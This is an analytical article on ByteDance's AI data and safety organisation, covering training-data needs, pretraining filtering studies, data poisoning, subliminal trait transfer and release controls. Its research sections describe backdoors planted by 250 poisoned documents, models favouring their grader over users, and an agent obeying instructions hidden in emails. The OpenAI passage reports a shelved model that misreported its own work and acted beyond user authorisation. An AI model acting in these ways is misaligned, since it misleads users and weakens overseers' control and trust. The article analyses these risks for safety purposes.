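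In 2022, research at DeepMind on a model called Chinchilla showed how to divide a fixed amount of computing between a larger model and more data. The two should grow in proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter:

10 trillion parameters × 20 = 200 trillion tokens

The research group Epoch AI once estimated that there were about 300 trillion tokens of public human text, after adjusting for quality and repetition. By this calculation, ByteDance would need two-thirds of it. The estimate was very uncertain, though, ranging from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

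The Chinchilla rule also assumes that the model uses all its parameters for every token. Training such a model takes about six operations per parameter per token, or 1.2 × 10²⁸ operations in total here. Assuming each chip sustained 400 trillion operations a second, ByteDance would need to run about 1.9 million chips for six months, which it almost certainly isn't doing.

Developers can reduce the cost by dividing much of the model into sub-networks called experts. For each token, a small part of the model called a router selects a few experts, and the others do nothing. If 5% of the parameters were active at a time, the same training would need about 95,000 chips. But it is then unclear which parameters to count:

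| Share of the 10 trillion parameters active at a time (assumed) | Active parameters | Tokens at 20 per active parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 trillion | 200 trillion |
| 10% | 1 trillion | 20 trillion |
| 5% | 0.5 trillion | 10 trillion |

The lower figures are probably too low. Active parameters determine most of the computation required, but inactive ones also store what the model has learned, and they need data too. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active at a time. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, or 400 per active parameter and 22 per parameter overall. At 400 tokens per active parameter, and assuming 5% of its parameters are active, ByteDance's model would again need 200 trillion tokens. DeepSeek's ratio may not apply to other models, however, and nobody has published the share of parameters that would be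 active in ByteDance's.

In his December talk, Zhu cited a more recent figure, an industry guess that leading American labs pre-train on nearly 200 trillion tokens, several times as many as Chinese companies. By the same guess, at least half of those tokens are synthetic, meaning that models wrote them. That would leave at most 100 trillion written by people, a third of Epoch AI's estimate for public text. The supply of human writing may therefore limit these labs less than the Chinchilla calculation suggests.

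Yicai reports from the same talk that a lab may have to generate about 1,000 trillion tokens of synthetic data to get 100 trillion usable ones. At an invented price of $0.10 per million tokens for running its own model, that would cost the lab $100 million. Seed's policy allows synthetic data as long as ByteDance's own models generate it. This mainly requires chips and a good model, which a purchasing department can't provide.

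At $10 per million tokens (also invented), buying the same 1,000 trillion from a closed rival would cost $10 billion. Few labs would distil on that scale. Zhu said a few trillion tokens could quickly improve a model, and 3 trillion would cost $30 million at that price. Refusing distillation therefore probably deprives Seed of a fairly small but very valuable part of its data, mostly for post-training. The need for far more pre-training data comes from the size of the model. Zhu himself said that training at a larger scale makes sense only with much more high-quality data.

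### What rivals spend

The leading American labs buy large amounts of the data that distillation could replace most directly. Cheng reports that Anthropic allocated more than $1 billion to data for reinforcement learning in 2025, and that the leading labs abroad spend several times as much on data as ByteDance and other large Chinese companies. If so, ByteDance's total data spending is probably far above the eight-figure budget reported for its world models and coding models.

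Suppliers of training data have grown fast. Mercor's annualised revenue quadrupled between 2025 and mid-2026, and its valuation reached $20 billion. About 91% of its revenue came from companies that make foundation models. Handshake, which began as a recruitment site for students, now recruits people such as doctors and lawyers to produce training data. Its revenue from this business rose from at most $10 million a year to nearly $1 billion in about a year, 字母榜 reports.

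Labs also pay for existing material. 超聚焦 describes a deal in which Google pays the discussion site Reddit about $60 million a year, and a project in which Anthropic bought millions of printed books, cut off their spines and scanned them. The scanning cost tens of millions of dollars. Anthropic had also downloaded millions of pirated books, and later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit. The settlement is better evidence of what it can cost to get data unlawfully than of what good data is worth, although 超聚焦 treats it as a sign of the data's worth.

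Anthropic's spending shows how expensive it is to train models without a stronger model to learn from. A lab at the frontier has few rivals worth copying, so it has to pay experts or build practice environments. ByteDance takes on much the same expense by refusing distillation, even though it is still behind the frontier.

### More data, or a separate department?

Refusing distillation requires more data but not a separate department. Other Chinese companies have expanded their data work without making a similar public promise. Tencent has its AI Data department, and both Tencent and Alibaba have raised their budgets for buying data. Anthropic has accused Alibaba of distilling Claude. If the accusation is true, Alibaba is using distillation while also buying more data.

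ByteDance would also need a large data operation for video, whatever its policy on distilling language models. Seedance can't learn from Claude's answers how a fight scene should look. Seedance was already among the best video models in the world, so ByteDance had no obviously stronger model to distill, and it still needed its huge evaluation team.

The planned giant model is further evidence against the need for a separate department. 陈 and 高 report that Xiang Liang, who heads Seed's foundation-model team, would lead the project with Shen Ke, who is responsible for language models' pre-training data. Seed's own department for pre-training data was created about two weeks later, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reorganizes Seed foundation-model team amid reported 5 trillion-parameter model plans* (2026). In December Zhu said that Seed itself was investing heavily in data pipelines and lawful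 purchases. He may have been including data that Wang's department buys for Seed, but at least some of the work that refusing distillation requires is happening inside the lab.

Enforcement is the one good reason why the refusal might call for a department outside Seed. A supplier's annotators can save time by using a rival's model to write their answers, and the buyer may never know. ByteDance was already checking for this in 2023, when it compared samples of its labelled data with GPT's responses. A central buyer could put the ban in every contract and test every delivery in the same way. It would also have less reason to ignore violations than Seed's researchers, some of whom had repeatedly asked for permission to distil.

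However, none of the reports says the AI data and safety department has this job. Yicai describes the technical checks as Seed's own. They include looking for unusual use of outside models and filtering open-source models' outputs out of the training data.

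## Does control of training data make models safer?

Putting data and safety in one department makes technical sense only if controlling a model's training data can make the model safer. Experiments suggest that it can, to some extent. Removing material from the data works best against specialised knowledge and less well against general skills or bad behaviour. Some risks come from how a lab trains its model, and clean data doesn't remove them.

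### Removing dangerous material

The closest commercial example comes from Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind Kimi K3. In October 2026 it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is Kimi K3 with much more post-training, according to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. The model became steadily better at hacking during this training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company traced the ability to security material in its mid-training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model, so it removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

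It then tested the effect using recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program. The scores below are from Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

| Model | Hacking tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
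| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the data cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |

The cuts reduced the model's gain over Kimi K3 by 9.5 percentage points, about a sixth of the 57.2 points it would have gained without them. Much of the hacking ability probably came from general coding practice, since finding and repairing a flaw takes most of the skills needed to exploit it. The cuts also came after Kimi K3's pre-training, so the model may have kept whatever it had already learned about hacking.

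The practical benefit is smaller still, because a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7% on the same test. But Moonshot said it wanted only to avoid making open models the most capable hacking tools available, and it didn't try to make this one harmless.

Filtering has worked better on specialised knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They used all the data for some models, and for the others they removed documents about biology that could help someone make a weapon.

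The researchers first ran a keyword search that flagged any document with at least two terms from a list, which caught 8.42% of the pre-training documents. In the strictest version, they discarded every flagged document. In a milder version, they used a small classifier to check the flagged documents from the last stage of training and put the harmless ones back. The whole process used less than 1% as much computing as the training.

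The filtered models scored no better than chance on the harder of two tests of weapons-related biology, and about as well as the unfiltered model on other subjects. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing knowledge by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant papers, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training could withstand.

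That isn't much protection in absolute terms, since the attack took about 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker's main difficulty would be getting good data. The harmless stand-in they used for such data cost more than $200,000 to make, including its tests.

Their filter also had a serious gap, because a model trained on the filtered data could still use the answer when the researchers gave it a passage containing it. An agent with a search tool might therefore find what its developer had removed. The experiments covered only text, on fairly small models that had not been trained as chat assistants, so they provide little evidence about Doubao and none about Seedance.

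Anthropic got a smaller effect from the same idea. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models from scratch, one with and one without material about CBRN weapons. They describe the models only as medium-sized. On a multiple-choice test where guessing scores 25%, filtering lowered accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%, which cut the margin over guessing by a third. The filtered model did about as well as the unfiltered one on most harmless subjects. The researchers didn't test whether fine-tuning would bring the knowledge back.

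The most useful lesson for a data department is that it can't judge a safety filter only by its accuracy on sample documents. Anthropic compared several classifiers this way, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions was the most accurate. But when Anthropic used it as a second check on real training data, the resulting model knew slightly more about these weapons than one trained on unfiltered data. A classifier that needed less compute and had learned from labelled examples worked better alone. Someone therefore has to train a model on the filtered data to test the filter, which requires the chips and expertise that Seed has.

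### Newer filtering methods

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried removing individual tokens from training data instead of whole documents. If a history article contains two sentences about a disease, this method can keep the rest of the article. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

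An unfiltered model could have matched the largest filtered model at predicting medical text with about 1/7,000 of the computing. When whole documents were removed instead, the figure was about 1/30. The largest model also scored at around chance on two medical exams, without a noticeable loss in other subjects. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging for a company planning a model with trillions of parameters, although the largest model tested had only 1.8 billion.

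*DETER* (2026) also uses medicine as a test case, and its results give a reason for caution. It compares filtering with "suppression", in which developers train the model against the unwanted text during pre-training. The paper reports that, at the largest scale tested, a filtered model caught up with an unfiltered one after fine-tuning on only 0.10 million tokens of medical papers. A suppressed model needed 2.09 million, which is still just 0.010% of the tokens used in pre-training.

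These figures are far below the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the experiments measured different things. *DETER* measured how well a model predicts medical writing in general, while *Deep Ignorance* tested it on particular facts. A model may pick up the vocabulary and style of medical papers quickly and still be unable to answer the factual questions. Given the disagreement, a single figure for how long filtering lasts would be misleading.

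Filtering also leaves a data supplier with less data to deliver. If ByteDance discarded 8.42% of a dataset of 200 trillion tokens, it would lose about 17 trillion, more than DeepSeek used to train DeepSeek-V3. A second check would save some of that. But ByteDance presumably calculates the return on a dataset from what it adds to a model, and it is hard to see how it would credit a team for leaving data out. A safety team inside the data department could raise concerns about a dataset before anyone pays for it, but could lose the argument to colleagues with delivery targets.

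Filtering pre-training data works just as well on any other unwanted subject. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that developers can use it to suppress information, and ByteDance could use the same software to filter out both weapons information and the political material it already has to remove.

### Knowledge and behaviour

Filtering seems to be much less reliable for changing how a model behaves. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) proposed building safety into a model from the start, partly by using a classifier to filter out unsafe text. When O'Brien and colleagues tested versions of the resulting models, the filtered ones didn't consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones.

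O'Brien and colleagues suggest an explanation. A recipe for a virus is precise and appears in few documents, so a model trained without those documents won't learn it. Rudeness, or a willingness to help with anything, doesn't require precise knowledge, and a model can learn it from all kinds of text. A model may even need some examples of bad behaviour in its training data to learn to recognise and refuse it. This hypothesis fits the results so far. If it is right, a data department could do more to limit weapons knowledge than to limit deception.

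A developer can also add good examples. According to the forum post *Claude is now alignment pretrained*, Anthropic now trains its models on many documents in which an AI assistant does the right thing in morally difficult situations. Commissioning and checking such documents is very close to the reported work of ByteDance's department, but the Seed alignment department specifies what the right thing is.

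Adding documents can also backfire. O'Brien and colleagues wrote false versions of biology papers to confuse the model about dangerous subjects, but training on them often raised the filtered models' scores on the test. The researchers suspect that the models still learned enough biology from the false papers to guess well.

### Corrupted data

In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported in *A small number of samples can poison LLMs of any size* that 250 corrupted documents were enough to plant a backdoor in every size of model they trained, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The backdoor was harmless and made the models write nonsense when a certain phrase appeared in their input.

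In these tests, an attacker needed about the same number of documents to corrupt each model, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest. People had often assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the data, which would make large models harder to corrupt. It's unclear whether the result holds for much larger models or for more dangerous behaviour.

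The result shows that random quality checks can do little against deliberate tampering. Suppose a dataset has 200 million documents (an invented figure), of which 250 are corrupt. A manual check of 4,000 documents, the minimum in China's standards, has about a 0.5% chance of including a corrupt one. If it did, the dataset would still pass, because the standards allow 160 failures in a sample of that size. A software check of 10% of the data would cover about 25 of the corrupt documents, but would help only if the software recognised them.

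Controlling where data comes from is more promising than checking samples of it afterwards. A central buyer could record the source of every document and limit who can change it after delivery. These controls work less well for material from the open web, where tampering with a public page can affect every company that later collects it. Seed would still need to test the finished model for backdoors.

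### Traits that pass from one model to another

A dataset can also be free of tampering, contain nothing objectionable and still pass on an unwanted trait. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model to love a particular animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of numbers. They threw away every answer that contained anything but numbers and fine-tuned a student model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student was more likely to name that animal. Misaligned behaviour passed from teacher to student in a similar way.

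The effect largely depended on the teacher and student starting from the same pre-trained model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers some evidence on why. In a language model, a trait such as loving cats corresponds roughly to a direction in its internal activity. For two versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model, the direction from one helped predict what the other would write under the influence of the trait, even in lists of numbers. This didn't work between unrelated models.

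Later experiments have given conflicting results on how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) mainly tested two open models, with 7 billion and 4 billion parameters. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that takes less computing power because it leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on. In one test, a student model that named wolves 8.9% of the time before training did so up to 50.4% of the time afterwards. When the researchers removed the standard instructions that had preceded every training example, the rate was only about 13%. The effect disappeared when they trained all the model's parameters. They concluded that subliminal learning is a fragile way to pass on behaviour.

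Other researchers have found the effect between unrelated models, though it is usually weaker. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model given a preference for cats wrote a million number sequences. A Qwen student trained on them named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, while a student based on Meta's Llama did so in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers. These students also used LoRA, and the researchers trained only one student for each setting.

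The transfer can be stronger for other traits. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) describes a Qwen teacher that researchers instructed to identify as GPT. They removed every mention of GPT from its output, but a student from Google's Gemma family ranked GPT first among possible identities after training on that output. More data made traits easier to detect in the student. Using a different model family may therefore reduce the risk, but it isn't a reliable safeguard.

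Inspecting the training data helps less than one might expect. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), the teacher model paraphrased ordinary text, and the researchers kept only faithful paraphrases. Training on the paraphrases still raised the student model's preference for dolphins by 19.1 percentage points, and by 18.1 points when the text contradicted that preference.

*The Balloon Effect* (2026) tested a more targeted fix on a 4-billion-parameter model. The researchers found a visible difference between the numbers that two teacher models wrote and removed it, but the trait still passed to the student at 104% of the original level. A wider ban on numbers reduced the transfer to 26%. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) reports that tracing the student's trait back to particular training examples is also unreliable.

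Checking the model that generated synthetic data may be more effective than filtering its output. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests recording which model wrote each piece of data and testing that model directly. The AI data and safety department could plausibly do both, since it handles the data and has a team that red-teams Seed's models. People who accept synthetic data need to know whether the model that wrote it is safe, which is a better technical argument for putting data and safety in one department than the filtering experiments provide.

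ByteDance's refusal to distil rivals' models gives it only partial protection, because its own models can pass on traits too. The risk is highest if one version of a Seed model writes post-training data for another version built on the same base model, because traits pass most easily between models that share a base. The risk should be lower when Seed uses an old model's outputs to pre-train an entirely new one.

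### Rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model learns largely from its own attempts at tasks and the scores a grader gives them, so there may be no finished dataset for a data department to inspect before training.

A model can also pick up unwanted traits from the scores used to train it. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a student model can pick up a hidden preference from a model that only judges its answers. As with number lists, it matters whether the student and the judge share a base model. In one experiment, all eight students moved in the expected direction when the judge was the same model, but only three of eight did when the judge came from another family.

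A model can also learn to put its grader's approval ahead of what its users want. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety research organisation, tested for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026). They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it followed. Later versions followed the grader more often.

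The experiment covered a single run, and the researchers had to create the conflict artificially. A model with ordinary safety training might behave differently. But the result is hard to explain by source data alone, because the versions came from the same run and differed in how much reinforcement learning they had received.

In the earlier example of programming tasks, the data department and Seed share responsibility for this problem. If the tests check whether a repair fixes the bug but not whether it breaks another part of the program, a model can score well with careless repairs. The data department could reduce the problem by writing better tests, but Seed decides how to turn the test results into rewards, whether to penalise shortcuts and how long to continue training. Moonshot's experience also suggests that both tasks and training matter, because hacking ability grew as the company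 increased post-training, and some of it came from the choice of tasks.

### Which department could do what

ByteDance hasn't published its division of work, so the table shows a likely one, inferred from the duties described in press reports and job advertisements.

| Method | AI data and safety department | Seed |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out dangerous documents | Reject them when buying or cleaning data | Filter the data that its own pre-training data department handles, and train models to test the filters |
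| Guarding against tampering | Record sources and restrict changes to stored data | Protect training jobs and check finished models for backdoors |
| Preventing inherited traits | Record which model wrote each item and red-team that model | Choose which models write data or judge answers |
| Filtering by token, or suppression | Label the unwanted text | Change the training process to use the labels |
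| Reinforcement learning | Supply tasks and tests | Set rewards, choose the mix of tasks and decide how long to train |

The data department has its best opportunities to make models safer before training starts, though even then it would share the work with Seed. Some newer methods would be entirely Seed's work. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes one in which developers confine dangerous knowledge to a small group of parameters during training. They can then delete those parameters from the public version and keep a complete version for trusted users, which they couldn't do just by buying data carefully.

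If Flow gives a model a search tool, the model may be able to look up what the data team left out.

No published test covers ByteDance's own practice. Seed has said that it removed harmful clips when preparing data for *Seedance 1.0*, but no one has published a comparison of ByteDance models with and without safety filtering, or measurements of inherited traits or reward-seeking in them. Such gaps are common in the industry. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that the documents developers publish with their models often omit how much data they filtered.

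Moonshot's comparison would be practical for ByteDance to copy, though neither the AI data and safety department nor Seed could easily run it alone. The AI data and safety department could remove one type of dangerous material from the training data, and Seed could train two versions of a model, one with the material and one without.

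## Which unit can hold back a release?

Suppose ByteDance ran that comparison and found that one type of training data had made a new model much better at breaking into computers. The result would matter only if somebody could then delay the launch, and the two departments' positions on the organisation chart don't show who can. In a Wallstreetcn analysis of 14 October 2026, 郑 found no public information on whether the Seed alignment department can join release reviews, demand further tests or pause a feature. Nobody has reported that the AI data and safety department has these powers either, although it ranks higher.

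### Rank and authority

According to 郑, a separate department gives safety work a stable leader and reporting line. The department's influence over release dates depends on the evaluation process, its resources and what it is allowed to do about a bad result.

Suppose ByteDance plans to release an agent on a Friday, and on Wednesday testers find it obeys instructions hidden in emails 8% of the time (an invented figure). If the testers answer only to the manager of the launch, that manager may decide 8% is acceptable without anyone else hearing about it. The manager has to defend that decision if the chief executive also sees the figure, and has to persuade the testers if they can stop the launch themselves. A team of five with that power would have more influence over the release than a top-level department that receives the results a week later.

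The rule for when nobody makes a decision also matters. If a company can launch a model unless a reviewer objects, the model goes out even when the testers run out of time. If a reviewer has to approve the launch first, the model waits.

Different people may control different parts of a launch. Seed trains a model, Flow puts it into Doubao, and ByteDance's cloud business sells other companies access to the model. A safety team might be able to keep a feature out of Doubao but have no say over what the cloud business sells.

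As chief executive, Liang Rubo can presumably stop any release, but he can act only on problems he hears about. "Adam Wang" reports directly to him, whereas Yan Lin, who heads the Seed alignment department, was last known to report to Wu Yonghui. A warning from Wang's testers might therefore reach Liang more easily than one from Yan's.

### Checks outside the company

The Chinese government can also hold back a release. Under Article 17 of the 2023 interim measures on generative AI, providers must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with regulators if their services could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, a company must test a public chatbot against the national standards, submit the results and register the chatbot before launching it. Regulators can refuse or delay the registration.

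This is a real power, but it doesn't extend to services abroad, such as Dola. The tests are also better at finding common problems than rare ones. The main standard allows the listed risks in up to 10% of sampled answers, so a model that gave dangerous help once in every 1,000 answers could easily pass.

Under the May 2026 guidance on agents, agents must stay within their authorisation and users keep the final decision. The guidance takes the form of "opinions", a type of Chinese government policy document that usually has less legal force than a regulation. According to 郑, the opinions also call for "behavioural fences", or limits on what an agent can do, and for supply-chain security.

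A company could turn these principles into a pre-release test. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a train ticket, and the cheapest fare requires a paid membership. The agent should ask before buying the membership. Testers could write 500 tasks like this one and count how often the agent goes ahead without permission. But 郑 mentions no pass mark in the opinions, so someone at the company would still have to decide whether, say, five failures were too many. The third-party testing in the opinions would be a stronger check if the outsiders tested the agent before launch and could publish their results.

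Testing before release can't catch everything. In late 2025 OWASP, a software security non-profit, listed the ten main risks of agent applications. They include attackers changing an agent's goal, misusing its tools or permissions, and poisoning its memory. As 郑 points out, these problems arise while the agent is using tools and outside systems, so companies also need permission controls and monitoring. For agents, the power to switch off a feature quickly may be as important as being able to delay a launch.

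### Seedance 2.0 and real people's faces

Seedance 2.0 is a well-documented example of ByteDance adding restrictions after the public found a problem. This happened in early 2026, before the data teams merged and before Seed set up its alignment department.

ByteDance opened a trial version of Seedance 2.0 on Jimeng, its AI creation platform, on 7 February, according to Sixth Tone's *Viral Deepfake Demo Prompts ByteDance to Limit New AI Video Tool*. Two days later Pan Tianhong, founder of the technology media outlet MediaStorm, showed that the model could recreate his voice, his office and the back of his body from a single photo. TechNode's *ByteDance suspends Seedance 2.0 feature that turns facial photos into personal voices* (2026) describes the voice as nearly identical to his own.

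A photo doesn't contain a voice, so the model had probably learned to connect this well-known presenter's face and voice from videos in its training data. If so, the people who selected and labelled the data had a chance to notice the risk before training began.

ByteDance banned uploads of photos of real people one day after the model went viral, without explaining why, according to Trivium China's *ByteDance stops uploads of human photos for seedance 2.0* (2026). Sixth Tone reports that by the official launch on 12 February, the system blocked direct uploads of celebrities' faces and required users to verify their identity before making videos of themselves. Although the purpose of a trial is to find problems before the full launch, this trial was open to the public, and anyone could have used it to imitate someone else during those first days.

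### The film studios' complaints

The official launch led to a larger dispute. Disney sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter alleging that the company had supplied the model with a pirated library of characters from Star Wars, Marvel and other franchises, according to CnTechPost's *ByteDance suspends global launch of Seedance 2.0 amid Hollywood copyright clash* (2026). Warner Bros. Discovery, Paramount Skydance, Netflix and Sony Pictures sent letters too. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the major Hollywood studios, then sent its first such letter to a major AI company. Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026) quotes the association's demand for "far more than general statements".

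ByteDance replied that it respected intellectual property and would strengthen its safeguards. *Seedance 2.0 sparks backlash* (2026), from the European Commission's IP Helpdesk, notes that the company didn't explain what it would change. Caixin's *ByteDance Halts Global Rollout of Seedance 2.0 Amid Copyright Dispute* (2026) includes a timeline, labelled as AI-generated, which says that Li Liang, a vice-president of Douyin, announced on 15 February that the model would temporarily stop generating realistic human faces and protected characters.

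In mid-March ByteDance put the global launch of Seedance 2.0 on hold. Reuters relayed the news from The Information in *ByteDance suspends launch of video AI model after copyright disputes* (2026) but couldn't verify it at first. Caixin confirmed it on 16 March with sources close to the company. The next day two American senators wrote to Liang Rubo asking ByteDance to shut the model down (Office of Senator Peter Welch, *Welch, Blackburn, Urge ByteDance to Immediately Shut Down ‘Seedance 2.0’*, 2026).

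ByteDance later added Seedance 2.0 to its video editor, CapCut, with an invisible watermark and a block on input images that contain real faces or copyrighted characters. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes these features but mentions the image block only for CapCut. It also lists other ways to use the model, including ByteDance's cloud services and outside providers. If those services didn't have the block, people could have avoided it by using one of them.

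ByteDance can therefore hold back a release, as it did for most of the world. But the known pressure came from studios threatening legal action, and no report attributes the decision to an internal safety test. It is unclear which unit made the decision. The people who spoke publicly about the restrictions came from Jimeng and Douyin, which suggests that product teams strongly influenced the decision, although the speakers may not have made it themselves.

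### Why the problems weren't fixed before release

A tester could easily have found both problems by uploading a presenter's photo and asking for a famous superhero. The public evidence doesn't show why the product launched with these problems, but there are at least three possible explanations. The testers may not have tried these things, in which case ByteDance needed better tests. They may have reported the problems to managers who accepted the risk, in which case more testing would have changed little. Or they may have objected but been unable to stop the launch, in which case they needed more authority.

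Testers may have had only ten days with the released version of the model before the public trial, although they could have tested earlier versions. The released version's identifier ends in 260128, which looks like the date 28 January 2026.

Seed's own evaluation also treated some of the risky abilities as strengths. Its technical report, *Seedance 2.0*, praises the model for "more accurate results for well-known IP references" when editing video. "IP" here presumably means famous characters and other protected material. Seed published the report in April, after the studios' letters. The test in which people tried to tell Seedance's videos from real ones helped Seed improve the visual style, but a safety reviewer could have read the same results as a warning about fake videos of real people. It therefore matters whether the results go to a product team or a safety team.

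The next version seems to have gone better. Seed launched Seedance 2.5 on 31 July, and users could now supply up to 30 reference images at once, according to ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026). On 17 August ByteDance and the MPA announced a memorandum of understanding on protecting films and television programmes. The protections were already in Seedance 2.5, according to PetaPixel's *ByteDance and Hollywood Reach Agreement Over AI Video IP Rights* (2026), which quotes the MPA's chairman as saying the two sides had worked on them for several months.

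TechNode's *ByteDance adds AI guardrails after MPA copyright dispute* (2026) reports that the MPA agrees ByteDance took its feedback and added safeguards. But The Next Web's *ByteDance signs a copyright pact with Hollywood’s MPA* reports that neither side has said what the safeguards are. *Seedance 2.5 начал блокировать создание дипфейков Круза и Питта*, from the Russian gaming site PlayGround.ru, relays a study that found Seedance 2.5 blocked attempts to use Hollywood material. This is encouraging, but it would be better to have the study's methods and failure rate.

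The MPA had in effect become an outside reviewer, with lawyers and a strong reason to keep checking. But it protects its members' films, and a private person whose face appears in a fake video has no comparable organisation to negotiate with ByteDance before the next release.

### Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, has a written policy for linking test results to safeguards, called the Responsible Scaling Policy. When a model reaches a capability level set in advance, 郑 explains, Anthropic has to strengthen its security and the safeguards on the model's use.

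Here is a simplified example with invented numbers. A company decides that a model is dangerous if it raises the share of novices who can complete a risky laboratory task from 10% to at least 30%. Testers find that a new model raises it to 35%. Even if the product team wants to release the model, the company can't do so until it adds stronger protections, such as better filters and tighter control over who can copy the model.

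The main advantage is that the company chooses the limit before it knows which product the limit will delay. For Seedance 2.0, ByteDance could have decided in advance, for example, to block photos of real people if listeners could identify the person from the generated voice in more than 20% of tests. Routine testing would then have found the problem Pan demonstrated.

A policy of this kind also has weaknesses, because the company writes the thresholds, usually runs the tests and can change the policy later. Thresholds also help only with risks that somebody has thought of. If nobody at ByteDance expected that a photo could be used to produce a voice, nobody would have set a limit for it.

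### OpenAI's shelved model

OpenAI, for example, has stopped a release because of its own tests. It had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October 2026. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the release over safety concerns. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) also reported the cancellation. OpenAI confirmed the decision that day and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026).

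In the Journal's article, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave two reasons for scrapping the release. The model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It was also worse at staying within what users had authorized: it pressed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI calls this second problem "scope authorization", and the Chinese opinions on agents are meant to prevent almost exactly that.

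The model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help, so OpenAI gave up something valuable. But customers would have noticed these failures, so the case is weaker evidence of how OpenAI would handle a risk that customers never see. It is also unclear who had the authority to make the decision. Jain explained it publicly, but may have had to convince someone more senior.

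Zeff calls the cancellation rare for a major AI developer. ByteDance may also have shelved models without telling anyone, so the lack of a known example doesn't prove that its safety teams have no power. Still, OpenAI stopped a model because of its own tests before the public could use it, whereas ByteDance restricted Seedance 2.0 after users and studios had found the problems.

### What ByteDance has disclosed

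ByteDance publishes some documents about its models. *Seedance 2.0* cites a model card (a document that describes a model and its tests) for Seed2.0, the predecessor of the agent model Seed2.1. The introduction to *Seedance 2.0* has one paragraph on safety, which mentions "a structured safety assessment framework" and continuous efforts to reduce risks but gives no test, result or limit that would stop a release.

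The report is much more detailed about quality. It cites a rating from Arena, an independent website where people compare videos from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. In April 2026, Seedance 2.0 ranked first for making videos from text, with a score of 1,450, 79 points ahead of Google's best model. The ranking is useful evidence that people like the videos, but it doesn't measure safety, since a convincing imitation of a celebrity could win votes.

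Seed promised in October to seek independent tests of its models, but neither 杨 nor AsiaOne reports whether those tests would come before a launch. ByteDance wasn't among the 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The signatories promised to publish thresholds for severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

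郑 argues that Seed now needs to publish specific procedures instead of more principles: which models and products its evaluations cover, where third-party tests fit into the release process, and how a bad result affects the decision to launch. ByteDance could settle much of this with a short rule, for example that no new agent goes into Doubao until Yan's team has approved its test results in writing, and that only Liang can overrule the team.
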